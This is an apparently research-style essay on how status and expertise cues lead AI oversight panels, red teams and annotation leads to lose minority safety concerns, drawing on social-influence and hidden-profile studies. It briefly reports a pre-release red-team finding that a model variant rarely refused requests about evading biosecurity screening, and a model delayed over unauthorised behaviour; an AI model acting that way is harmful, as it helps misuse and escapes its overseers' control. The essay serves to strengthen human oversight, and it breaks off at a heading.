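# Designing human oversight panels so that expertise cues do not suppress dissent

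## Oversight panels, expertise cues and the ways a concern gets lost

An oversight panel is a small group of people who jointly judge whether an AI system, one of its outputs or a label attached to that output is acceptable. AI companies use such panels to decide whether to release a model, sort through testers' findings and settle whether an answer counts as safe. Panel members usually know who holds a doctorate, who runs a department and who designed the tests, and they give those people's views more weight. Giving some views more weight is partly useful, because some members know more than others about the question at hand. But it can also lead a panel to pass over a sound objection because of who raised it, or lead the person with the objection to keep quiet.

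A minority concern is a reason for caution, or a judgment, that one or a few panel members hold and the rest do not. Stating or recording it is dissent. A minority concern may be wrong, and a panel that acted on every one would approve very little. But a panel that dismisses a concern because of the rank of the member who holds it has not learned whether the concern was right.

### Three kinds of panel

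OpenAI has a release board called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the group reviews test reports on a new model and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. The group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says that the safeguards for a model called Astra meet this standard, after several weeks in which the company had held back parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. No instrument measures whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a related decision, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as a "holistic judgment" that draws on test scores, expert red-teaming and consultations. People who look at the same scores can honestly disagree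 about such judgments, which leaves room for rank to influence the outcome.

Concerns do sometimes get through. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against the danger of unauthorised behaviour, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont does not say how many researchers raised concerns or how senior they were, so we cannot tell whether one junior employee would have had the same effect.

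A red team tries to make a model misbehave before anyone else does. Its members work through many test runs and then have to agree on a short list of findings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how little time they may have. SecureBio's biosecurity testers got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Their most consequential finding was that an early variant, run without the separate classifiers that check for dangerous biology, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. Earlier models tested in the same condition had refused more. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout,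 so a team could have argued over how much the finding mattered.

Annotators label AI outputs, and developers use the labels to train and test models. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a bad week and then asks how many painkiller tablets are too many. The chatbot states the maximum daily dose and suggests asking a pharmacist. Two annotators mark the answer safe. The third marks it unsafe because she reads the question as a possible sign of suicidal intent that the chatbot missed. The project needs one label, so a lead annotator reviews all three and chooses the final one, a step called adjudication. The annotators may never speak to each other, but they are in effect a panel with ranked members if the lead sees names, job grades or past accuracy scores beside the labels.

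### What members can see of one another

Members of an oversight panel cannot directly observe what their colleagues know. Bunderson and Barton's *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* starts from the fact that group members must instead infer expertise from characteristics they can observe, which vary in how accurate and dependable they are.

An expertise cue is any visible sign that a member knows more, such as a title, a degree, seniority or an assigned expert role. Status cues are a broader category that includes any visible sign of social standing, such as age, gender or manner of speech, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Burrill, in a thesis on how people give off and read such cues, describes how members of a task group use them to infer a person's standing, and how differences in standing then affect how much influence one member has over another.

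Cues also differ in how relevant they are to the question before the panel. "Ran the biosecurity tests" is a task-specific cue, which identifies a member who has handled evidence the others have only read about. "Distinguished scientist" is a general cue, which shows that somebody once thought highly of the member's work, but on a panel about biological misuse that work may have been in chip design. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, draws a similar distinction between specific cues, which are relevant to the task, and diffuse cues, which come from social categories. A prestigious scientific title doesn't fit neatly into either category, since people earn it through knowledge, but perhaps not knowledge of the question before the panel.

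Bunderson studied self-managed production teams in a large high-technology firm and found that members used both kinds of cue to judge who was expert. The teams performed best when they relied on the task-relevant cues, according to WashU's *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues*. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to AI oversight. A production team can often see before long whose advice worked, but a board that judges the chance of a rare catastrophe may go for years without finding out. Without such feedback, general titles probably have more influence on who is seen as expert.

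### Why members give way

A panel member who drops an objection after a respected colleague has spoken may have changed her mind, or she may still object but be unwilling to say so. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these two processes the names that researchers still use. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". It is sensible to take others' views into account in this way, because they may know better. Normative influence is an influence to conform to what others expect. People sometimes say what they do not believe to avoid ridicule, a colleague's irritation or the feeling that they have let the group down.

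Informational and normative influence usually occur together, and either can produce conformity, which means moving one's stated judgment towards that of others, with or without a change of belief. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion. A member who gave way under normative influence still holds her concern when the meeting ends and might report it through another channel, but one who was persuaded by informational influence no longer has a concern to report, even if she was right at the start.

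Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two by experiment. They asked 101 psychology students at New York University which of three lines matched a given line. The task was easy, but on two-thirds of the trials the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with these others, who were accomplices of the experimenters, went along with the error 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button did so 5.92 times. Being out of sight therefore helped somewhat, although the experimenters admitted that some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous.

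Another condition is more troubling for oversight panels, which are also groups with a common task. Deutsch and Gerard kept the partitions and the buttons but told the students that they formed a group, and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.47 errors, more than double that of the comparison condition. Seven of the fifteen students mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others, while nobody in the comparison condition did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence. The shared prize may also have given students a reason to trust that the others were being careful, and the error counts alone do not rule this out. Still, the students did worse even though they had an incentive to be accurate.

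The students were strangers of equal rank judging the length of lines, so the experiment tested the pressure of standing alone, not the effect of credentials. A credential plausibly adds to both influences, because its holder is more likely to know better and is usually someone whose good opinion is worth keeping.

### From noticing to the record

Before a minority concern can affect anything, somebody has to notice it, voice it, get the panel to weigh it, and have it recorded. Suppose only a junior tester on a red team in SecureBio's position has noticed that the model has stopped refusing. Her most eminent colleague, who has not read the transcripts, thinks the problem is minor because the classifiers in the public version will catch the requests the model should refuse. His argument has merit, but so does her concern, because the model's own refusals are what remains if the classifiers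 fail.

Noticing a problem depends mostly on access and attention. She saw the problem because she read the transcripts, and her colleague's title didn't prevent this. One member often knows a fact that the others don't. Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the best option becomes clear only after members pool such facts.

At the next stage, the title starts to matter. Suppose he speaks first and tells the meeting that the safeguards look solid. She may conclude that he has seen something she has missed, perhaps a later test of the classifiers, and decide that her observation is not worth the team's time. Or she may remain sure of it but decide that contradicting him in front of the others would hurt her more than it would help. The rest of the team cannot tell that she has held something back, let alone why, and may well count her silence as agreement.

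If she does speak, the panel still has to judge whether her claim is true and how much it matters, which here would mean opening the transcripts or running the test again. A visible credential lets the panel skip that work by comparing the two speakers instead of their claims. Adopting his view because of who he is is called deference. Deference can be reasonable when the eminent member has examined the same evidence, but here he has not, and the panel is relying on a general cue to expertise instead of a task-specific one. The panel may feel that it gave her a fair hearing because she was able to speak and everyone was polite.

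A concern can survive discussion and still be left out of the record. Panels write for people who were not in the room, and they mostly record a conclusion and the reasons for it. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. Whoever drafts that document could include a concern among those conditions, but neither commitment extends to the views of members who disagreed. In the imagined red team, the eminent colleague might well do the drafting. If he writes that "the team" considers the finding minor, the tester has to reopen a closed argument with him to correct the sentence.

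Concerns are lost most completely in annotation. If the project keeps only the final label after the lead annotator has chosen "safe" for the painkiller answer, the entry looks the same as one on which all three annotators agreed. A developer who trains a model on it cannot know that anyone objected.

### The opposite error

Ignoring credentials and giving every panel member an equal say would also be a mistake. Bunderson and Barton describe how groups defer to members who seem like experts but are not, and overlook members who have valuable expertise but do not seem like experts. The research they review suggests that groups perform better when members correctly identify the more expert among them and defer to them.

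If the third annotator spent six years answering calls on a crisis line, she is probably the best judge of that conversation on the project. A simple majority vote would still discard her label, and so would a lead who sees three anonymous labels and sides with the two. A task-specific expertise cue would have saved the minority concern here, but a design that hides everybody's background would hide hers as well. A panel needs to weight each judgment by how likely it is to be right on the question at hand, so equal weighting is correct only when the members are equally good judges of that question.

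In a hypothetical panel, three people must decide whether a model is safe to release. The senior member is right about such questions 80% of the time, and the two junior members are each right 70% of the time. The senior member's credential therefore correctly identifies the best individual judge, and a panel that ignored it would lose useful information. Real panels rarely have accuracy figures for their members and must rely on titles instead.

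Suppose the senior member considers the model safe and both juniors consider it unsafe. The panel can follow its best judge or the majority, and the percentages alone are not enough to determine which is wiser. The answer depends largely on whether the two juniors reached their view separately or one picked it up from the other. There is also a fair chance that the panel never faces this choice, because if the senior speaks first, a junior who came in with doubts may say "safe" as well, and the others will hear agreement instead of two objections.

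## How a credential becomes influence

A title can sway a group on questions where its holder has no special knowledge. Torrance (1954) found that pilots in B-26 bomber crews had more influence over crew decisions than navigators, who had more than gunners. Pilots kept this advantage even when they were wrong, and when the crew had to make up a story from an ambiguous prompt, a task for which flying experience is no help. In *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971) gathered more than a dozen findings of this kind, from hospital ward rounds to juries, and proposed a theory to explain them.

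Status characteristics theory, from sociology, applies to people who share a task, believe it has better and worse answers, want to get it right, and think it legitimate to rely on one another's opinions. Most oversight panels fit that description, at least when their members care more about getting the answer right than about finishing on time.

### From a title to an expectation

A credential starts to become influential when some panel members have it and others don't. If only one member has a doctorate, it becomes salient, which means that people notice it and are ready to use it in deciding whom to follow. A doctorate that everyone has gives nobody a reason to follow one member over another.

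Members then treat the difference as relevant to the task unless they already believe it is not. Berger and colleagues call this the burden-of-proof assumption, because a cue's irrelevance has to be proved. Their example is a professor and a student who play basketball. Most people think academic rank is unrelated to athletic skill, so the professor's rank doesn't count on the court. Few people have a settled belief about whether eminence in chip design carries over to judging biological misuse, and those without one tend to assume it does.

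Members combine this cue with what else they know about each person to form a performance expectation, a belief about how good that person's contributions will be. They seldom do this deliberately. The expectation then affects whom they ask for an opinion, who offers one, whose suggestions they approve and who gives way in a disagreement. These effects probably reinforce one another, since a member whom nobody asks has few chances to show that the others underrated her.

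### Staged disagreements

Berger designed a laboratory procedure that isolates the last of these behaviours, giving way. Two participants sit behind partitions, out of each other's sight. They look at a series of large rectangles made up of small black and white ones, and judge whether black or white covers more of each. The difference is too small to see, so they are more or less guessing, but the experimenter tells them that every rectangle has a correct answer. Each participant makes a first choice, sees what looks like the partner's choice, and then makes a final one. The experimenter controls what each participant sees, and can make the partner appear to disagree as often as the study requires. The researchers measure the proportion of disagreements after which participants stay with their first choice, written as P(S).

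Moore was the first to test the theory this way, in 1968. He recruited 85 students from a junior college and told 45 of them that their partner attended a nearby high school and the other 40 that their partner was at Stanford. Students who thought they had more education than their partner stuck to their answers more often than students who thought they had less. Moore also told about half of each group that people from the higher-level school did better at the task, but this made no significant difference. The burden-of-proof assumption predicts this result, because the students should already have assumed that the better-educated partner would do better. With so few students, though, Moore could easily have missed a modest effect.

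Berger and colleagues repeated the test with 180 Air Force staff sergeants. They told each sergeant that his partner was either a captain or an airman third class, always from a distant unit, so that neither had authority over the other. Sergeants who knew only the partner's rank kept their first answer 81% of the time against an airman and 75% against a captain. Another group also heard that the higher-ranking man had scored higher on an army aptitude test, and that high scorers were better at judging the rectangles. In that group, the figures were 88% and 74%. The extra information made sergeants keep their answers more often against airmen but hardly changed how often they gave way to captains, so a captain's rank alone was apparently enough to influence them.

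A gap of six percentage points is not large, but it came from rank alone, on a task unrelated to rank. The gap could be larger or smaller on an oversight panel. It might be smaller because a tester who has read the transcripts has good reason to hold out, whereas the sergeants had no evidence of their own and so had little reason not to yield. It might be larger because the senior member of a meeting may also speak first and longest, an effect the laboratory figures exclude because both partners had exactly one turn on every trial.

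### The arithmetic

Berger, Fisek, Norman and Zelditch turned the theory into a set of equations in a 1977 book. They treat each cue as a chain of reasoning that links a person to success or failure at the task. Balkwell (1990), in *Status Characteristics & Social Interaction*, explains how to count the links. "She is good at this task, and people who are good at it succeed" has two. A three-link version goes through the opposite case: "She is good at this task, which is the reverse of being bad at it, and people who are bad at it fail." A general title needs a longer chain. "He is a distinguished scientist, distinguished scientists are able people, able people will be good at this task, and people who are good at it succeed" has four links, or five through the opposite case.

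Each chain has a strength, f, between 0 and 1, and longer chains are weaker. The chains that point to success combine into a positive value, and those that point to failure into a negative one:

e(positive) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

e(negative) = −[1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…]

The sum of the two is the expectation, e. Because of the multiplication, each further cue in the same direction adds less than it would alone, so a second prestigious title matters less than the first. The chance that a person holds her ground in a disagreement is then

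P(S) = m + q[e(self) − e(other)]

Here m is the chance of holding firm against an equal, and q measures how strongly expectations affect behaviour. Researchers estimate both from experiments.

Suppose a junior tester disagrees with a senior scientist who has a distinguished title but no particular knowledge of the tests. If the four-link and five-link chains have strengths of 0.15 and 0.05, the senior's expectation is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95), or 0.1925. The junior's is −0.1925, because each cue counts for one person and equally against the other. The junior is therefore at a disadvantage of 0.385. *Group Membership and Social Influence* (Barnum and Markovsky, 2007) used an advantage of the same size for another cue with no established link to the task.

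*Eliminating the effects of a status characteristic* (Freese and Cohen, 1972) first reported an experiment that set a general cue against task-related ones. Estimates from its data are 0.6467 for m and 0.1314 for q, so the junior's chance of holding her ground is 0.6467 − (0.1314 × 0.385), or about 60%.

Now suppose everyone on the team also knows that the junior ran the tests and the senior did not. This task-specific cue has chains of two and three links, and plausible round numbers for their strengths are 0.60 and 0.30. Together they give her a positive value of 1 − (0.40 × 0.70), or 0.72. After subtracting 0.19 for the title she lacks, her expectation is about 0.53 and the senior's is about −0.53. Her chance of holding firm rises to 79%. If the senior ran the tests instead, both cues count against her and her chance falls to 44%.

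| What the two members know about each other | Junior's advantage | P(S), Freese and Cohen's data | P(S), Moore's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between them | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| Senior has a distinguished title | −0.385 | 60% | 63% |
| Senior has the title, junior ran the tests | +1.055 | 79% | 71% |
| Senior has the title and ran the tests | −1.548 | 44% | 57% |

The strengths of the short chains are the least certain part of the calculation, but raising them to 0.80 and 0.40 would only raise the 79% figure to 83%. The choice of experiment matters more, because q is only 0.0557 in Moore's data, so every cue has less than half the effect.

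In the table, the distinguished title alone raises the junior's rate of yielding by only about five points, and even equals give way in about a third of disagreements. Most of the yielding in these experiments therefore comes from uncertainty about the task and would happen without any titles. Knowing who ran the tests makes a far bigger difference than the title does, which suggests that a panel can help its junior members more by showing who did the relevant work than by removing titles.

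That conclusion depends on q being reasonably stable, but q varies a good deal. Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, carried out the first formal meta-analysis of this research, on 26 experiments, and found that apparently minor features of the procedure altered the results. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, extended the list to 28. Their estimates of q are positive in every study, with a simple average of about 0.10, but range from 0.005 to 0.22. Estimates of m range from 0.50 to 0.79. These results are good evidence that higher expectations bring more influence, but a much less reliable guide to how much more they would bring in a new setting.

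The medium explained some of the variation between experiments. Compared with the original procedure, q was about 0.04 higher when participants introduced themselves over closed-circuit television and about 0.05 lower in one computerised version. Perhaps status is harder to ignore when people can see and hear the person who has it. But the comparison included only five video experiments and four computerised ones, and the medium left much of the variation unexplained.

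Thye and Kalkhoff also looked at the participants whom researchers had excluded, usually for being suspicious of the set-up or not caring about the shared task. In studies that excluded more people, the remaining participants yielded more readily. This makes sense if the excluded participants were the stubborn ones, and it means the published figures may exaggerate how often people yield. The effect of status itself, q, did not depend on how many people a study excluded.

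### Why juniors go along

Expectations explain why a senior member's view carries weight, but they do not fully explain why a junior member who thinks she is right would accept being overruled. Ridgeway and Nakagawa (2017), in *Is Deference the Price of Being Seen as Reasonable?*, argue that the group rewards her for deferring. Each member may want high standing for herself, but she wants everyone else to defer to whoever seems most able, because the group is then more likely to succeed. Each member therefore faces pressure from all the others to defer. When a low-ranking member gives way, the others conclude that she can at least recognise good judgment, and they give her some respect for being reasonable. Resisting might raise her standing, but the others are sceptical of her from the start, so she could easily end up worse off.

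A credential can shape how much influence panel members have even when they disagree about how much each of them deserves. Each member needs only a rough idea of what the others expect of her, so a tester can defer to her colleagues while privately convinced that they have underrated her.

To test the argument, Ridgeway and Nakagawa recruited 188 American adults online and gave them a made-up test of word meanings. They told participants that they had scored 3 out of 10 and that their two fictitious teammates had scored 6 and 7. Participants then rated how the teammates would see them if they deferred or resisted in a disagreement. These low-status members expected deference to earn them respect. In two further experiments, higher-status members did respect those who deferred, and members who received that respect were more committed to the group. A fourth study, with a nationally representative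 sample, supported these findings.

The low scorers in the first study were imagining a disagreement, and their low status came from a test of the skill the team needed, so deferring to better scorers was fairly sensible. This doesn't settle whether people earn the same respect by deferring to an irrelevant title, although the theory implies that they would as long as the group believes in the title. If so, a chair who praises a junior reviewer as "pragmatic" for dropping an objection is rewarding deference with respect, and the other juniors will notice.

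The way a junior speaks also affects how her colleagues receive her. In *Expertise in your midst*, Loyd, Whitson and Thomas-Hunt (2010) had high- and low-status experts share knowledge that only they had, using either a powerful or a powerless style of speech. The experts had more influence when their style matched their status (powerful for high-status experts, powerless for low-status ones), partly because listeners liked them better. If a junior tester says flatly that the safeguards have failed, her colleagues may resent it, but if she hedges, they may remember the problem as a small one. Loyd and colleagues advise low-status experts to make sure listeners know about their expertise before speaking forcefully. On a panel, the chair could do this for her by mentioning, before she reports, that she ran the tests.

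### Rank or belonging

Psychologists in the social identity tradition explain influence differently. In their view, we are influenced mainly by people we regard as members of our own group. We expect to agree with them, so when they disagree with us we start to doubt ourselves. When an outsider disagrees, we can attribute the disagreement to his being an outsider. On this account, a company's senior scientist sways its junior staff partly because he is one of them, and an equally qualified outside reviewer would have less effect.

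Barnum and Markovsky tested whether group membership matters when status is equal. They asked male students to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, told them that they preferred Klee, and described their partner as a fellow Klee admirer, a Kandinsky admirer or neither. The students then judged rectangles in the usual way. They kept their own answer in 56% of disagreements with a fellow admirer and 63% of disagreements with either of the other partners. A trivial shared taste had about as much effect as military rank had on the sergeants. Outsiders had no less influence than partners about whom the students knew nothing, so the difference seems to come from extra influence for insiders rather than a penalty for outsiders. However, the results cover only 65 of the 98 students, and the groups were weak enough that the study might have missed a real penalty.

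Status and membership both have an effect, so it is more useful to ask when each one matters. In *Bridging the Gap*, Oldmeadow, Collett and Little (2008) told 60 undergraduates at the University of Exeter that they had scored 6 out of 25 on a first task and that their partner had scored 22. The first task was very similar to the main one for half of the students and unrelated to it for the other half. Some students also learned that their partner was on their degree course and had similar tastes, while the rest learned that their partner studied something else.

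| Partner's high score was on | Partner from the same group | Partner from a different group |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant task | 54% | 63% |
| An irrelevant task | 52% | 36% |

*How often students changed their answer to match the partner's*

Belonging to the same group as the student made no significant difference to the partner's influence when the partner had a relevant skill, but it made a large difference when the skill was irrelevant. A partner with an irrelevant skill had about as much influence as one with a relevant skill, as long as the student saw the partner as a member of the same group. Each condition had only 15 students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but an earlier experiment in the same paper, with smokers and non-smokers, also found that group membership did not matter when the partner's skill was relevant.

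These results are a problem for the simple form of status characteristics theory, which predicts that an irrelevant credential will carry over to the task no matter who holds it. They also suggest that in-house panels are most likely to be misled by a respected colleague who is eminent in the wrong field, such as a distinguished chip designer on a biosecurity review. An outside reviewer may lose little influence by being an outsider if the panel knows that her experience bears directly on the question.

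The balance between status and membership also depends on how much people care about the group. Beavan (2024), in *Effects of Group Status and Identity Alignment on Social Influence*, ran three experiments with groups based on an invented thinking style, on home state, and on gender and race. Partners from the participant's own group were generally more influential whatever their status. In the first and third experiments, this was especially true for participants who identified strongly with the group. A threat to the group's identity increased the influence of high-status partners, including those from outside, rather than strengthening loyalty to the group as Beavan had expected. If the same holds in companies, staff might rely more on prestigious people when outside criticism has put them on the defensive.

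### Changing what people expect

If a title works by creating an expectation of competence, evidence to the contrary should weaken its effect. Freese and Cohen tested this by giving participants a general cue that favoured one partner and results on two specific abilities that favoured the other. They concluded that the ability results eliminated the effect of the general cue. They thought people discard a piece of information that conflicts with the rest.

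Other researchers doubted that people had discarded any cues. Berger, Fisek and Crosbie (1970), in *Multi-characteristic status situations and the determination of power and prestige orders*, had already found that people combine conflicting cues. Balkwell later fitted both explanations to Freese and Cohen's data and could reject neither, though combining fitted slightly better. Two other experiments favored combining more clearly. It fitted Webster and Driskell's data very well, while discarding did not fit, and it fitted data from Zelditch and colleagues closely, while discarding fitted marginally at best.

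For a panel, the dispute is about how much of a title's effect remains once members also have evidence of competence. In the worked example, the junior who ran the tests keeps her position 79% of the time against a colleague with a distinguished title, compared with 84% if the colleague lacked the title. So if people combine cues, evidence of competence can more than make up for low rank, but the rank still makes her slightly more likely to give way in each disagreement.

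It may also be possible to prevent people from generalising. In a separate experiment, Freese tested participants on a made-up skill at guessing the meaning of foreign words. He told some that people with this skill were also good at predicting social behaviour, and others that such people were bad at it. Everyone then did the rectangles task. The word test affected who gave way only among participants who thought that the two skills went together. Learning that a talented person is poor at something else seems to have stopped participants from treating the talent as a sign of general ability. A panel could try something similar by listing what each expert's experience does not cover, though nobody appears to have tested this on reviewers.

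Reminding members that they are all equals looks less promising. An early experiment found that status mattered less to junior college students when they learned that their partner was the same age. But Balkwell reviewed later studies and concluded that a shared characteristic matters only if people have been given a reason to connect it with the task. In one of those studies, Martin and Sell stressed to participants that their partner was the same age and sex and in the same university year, and the results fitted a model in which these similarities had no effect.

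A panel can also accidentally give an irrelevant credential more influence. In an experiment that Berger and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that they normally paid 25 cents a trial to people who were good at judging rectangles and 10 cents to people who were not. They said they had no time to test for that skill, so they would set pay by scores on the word test. Participants knew this was arbitrary, but the word scores still later affected who gave way. A company that pays a famous adviser more than the other reviewers for the same work could give the panel a similar reason to believe that fame and good judgment go together.

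## What goes unsaid in mixed-status groups

Suppose three members of a release board have to decide whether to release or hold a model. All of them know the same four reasons to release it. Each also knows two reasons to hold it that the others don't, because they divided up the test reports before the meeting. So each member arrives favouring release, by four reasons to two. Together, however, they know six reasons to hold the model, and if the reasons are about equally strong, the board should hold it.

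This makes the decision a hidden profile. Every member knows the four reasons to release before the discussion (shared information), but only one member knows each of the six reasons to hold (unshared information). A vote at the start of the meeting would unanimously favor release, which would be the wrong decision. Discussion could correct it, but only if members mention enough of the six reasons, and nobody knows that there are six.

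### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that a discussion is a biased sample of what the members know. People rarely mention everything they know, and a fact that several people know has several chances of coming up. If n members know a fact and each independently mentions it with probability p, the chance that the group hears it is

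1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each board member mentions any given fact with probability 0.5. A reason that all three know has an 87.5% chance of coming up, while a reason that only one knows has a 50% chance. On average, the board hears 3.5 of the four reasons to release and three of the six reasons to hold. The discussion still favours release, even though nobody is shy or deliberately hiding anything.

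Now suppose one member is senior and the two juniors mention each fact they know with probability 0.25. On average, the board hears about 2.9 reasons to release and two to hold. The juniors' reticence removes a third of the reasons to hold but less than a fifth of the reasons to release, because the senior member can still mention the shared reasons to release but not the reasons to hold that only a junior knows. The board loses even more of the reasons to hold if the juniors did all the testing and each know three, while the senior member knows none.

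| Chance of mentioning a known fact | Reasons to release heard | Reasons to hold heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for everyone | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 for the senior, 0.25 for the juniors | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| The same, but only the juniors know reasons to hold | 2.9 | 1.5 |

If all members mention facts at the same rate, each must mention about 63% of what they know before the average discussion favours holding. If the juniors mention facts at half the senior's rate, and each member knows two of the reasons to hold, even a senior who mentions everything can only bring the average discussion to a tie, with four reasons for holding and four against.

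Real reasons differ in weight, and one serious finding could outweigh four reassuring ones. The calculation is also too optimistic in one respect. Stasser and Titus expected people to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because those facts come to mind more easily and partly because group members expect one another to argue for a side. All three board members initially favour release, so they would probably mention reasons to hold less often than reasons to release.

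### How groups do in practice

Stasser and Titus tested the idea on psychology students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, the other two had four of each, and the rest of each profile was neutral. In some groups every student read everything, while in the others each student read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

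Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83% chose the best candidate. Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information did so, although their members had the same facts between them. Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. When each student's facts favoured the same weaker candidate, the share of students who preferred him rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. After discussion, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already known, but not significantly more of his bad ones.

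Seven of the divided groups chose the best candidate, and all seven included at least two students who had favoured him from the start. This is discouraging for a panel on which only one person has a concern.

Many later experiments found the same preference for shared facts. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. In the 23 studies that measured it, the correlation between whether a fact was shared and how much groups discussed it was 0.69, where equal attention would give roughly zero. The correlation was 0.86 for tasks without a provably correct answer and 0.62 for tasks with one. A release decision is the first kind of task, since nobody can prove that safeguards are sufficient, but the 0.86 figure comes from only four studies. Groups favour shared facts less when they have less than half an hour to talk or when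 they have few options, as a board choosing between release and delay does.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams performed better when they shared more information. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only some members had, and 0.32 for general openness. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes Lu, Yuan and McLeod's (2012) separate analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how many of the unshared facts a group mentioned, but only 0.25 with how much of its discussion it spent on them. Mentioning each fact seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

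Talking more about what everyone already knows may not improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups discussed shared facts more than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A board that spends another half-hour on benchmark scores everyone has read might feel more thorough without being more likely to get the answer right.

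Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch report that teams also shared more when their members were similar and when more of them could have found the answer alone. But an oversight panel needs people with different knowledge to share it. Companies put a biologist, a security engineer and a policy specialist on the same panel because each knows things the others don't.

### When the junior member has the key facts

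Stasser and Titus studied students of equal status. *Information Suppression and Status Persistence in Group Decision-Making* (Hollingshead, 1996) compared groups of equals with three-person groups of mixed status. In the mixed groups, only the low-status member received the facts needed to make the best decision, while in the groups of equals a randomly chosen member received them. The mixed groups mentioned these facts less often and made worse decisions, whether they met in person or communicated by computer.

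A low number of references could mean that the low-status member kept quiet, or that she spoke and nobody took up the point. The two problems need different remedies. The experiment also doesn't show that mixed groups are worse in general, because their low-status member always had the key facts. A mixed group might have done well if its senior member had had them. But on a red team the most junior people often read the most transcripts, so Hollingshead's arrangement is realistic.

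Communicating by computer made members share less information overall and seem less influential. So a company can't expect to solve the problem just by moving its review meeting to a chat channel, at least if members still know who is senior.

In *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* (2001), Wittenbaum and Park suggest that people seem more capable to one another when they mention things the others already know. Members already regarded as capable don't need this approval, so they can bring up unfamiliar facts more freely. A low-status member may first repeat familiar facts to earn respect, and only later risk mentioning the new ones that would make her useful. In *Member Status and Information Exchange in Decision-Making Groups* (2005), Wittenbaum and Bowman also explore the idea that status helps explain the general preference for shared information and affects who shares what.

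On this account, a junior tester might first agree that the benchmark results look good, planning to raise the missing refusals once the others take her seriously. If the chair ends the discussion after twenty minutes, she may never mention them. Wittenbaum and Park advise groups to allow plenty of time, appoint leaders and tell members who has which expertise. Their advice about time seems to conflict with the finding that shorter discussions favour shared facts less. Both could be right if longer meetings bring out more unshared facts but also much more repetition of shared ones.

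Doctors show the same preference for shared facts when diagnosing patients. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) asked three-person teams of physicians to diagnose two imaginary patients. They gave some facts to every member and divided the rest among them. Shared facts came up earlier and more often than unshared ones. But the team leaders repeated far more case information than the other members, and repeated unshared facts at an increasing rate as the discussion went on. In a second *Diagnosing groups* paper, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) found that leaders also asked more questions. Bringing out unshared facts, but not shared ones, made the teams' diagnoses more accurate.

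*Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000) studied 24 teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient, and the team then discussed the diagnosis. Teams were wrong significantly more often when the correct diagnosis depended on facts that appeared in only one version. The study had no teams of equal rank for comparison, so the higher error rate shows the effect of dividing up the facts, not of the members' ranks. The result is good evidence that professional training doesn't protect a team from a hidden profile.

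Being seen as an expert doesn't necessarily make people share more of what only they know. Thomas-Hunt, Ogden and Neale (2003), in *Who's Really Sharing?*, studied groups whose members had different areas of knowledge. Members whom the others saw as experts emphasised shared knowledge and other members' unique knowledge more than non-experts did, but they did not emphasise their own unique knowledge any more. This doesn't fit easily with Wittenbaum and Park's claim that high-status members discuss more unshared information, unless much of that information came from someone else. It does fit the physician studies, in which leaders increasingly repeated unshared facts. Perhaps a senior reviewer can best support a junior colleague's finding by repeating it and asking her about it.

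Thomas-Hunt and colleagues also compared members who had social ties to others in the group with members who had none. The isolated members participated more in the discussion and put more emphasis on what only they knew. Other members thought better of them for it, but thought worse of a socially connected member who did the same. If this carries over to AI companies, an outside reviewer may find it easier to raise an unfamiliar problem than an employee who has to keep working with the rest of the panel.

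### Groups that start out disagreeing

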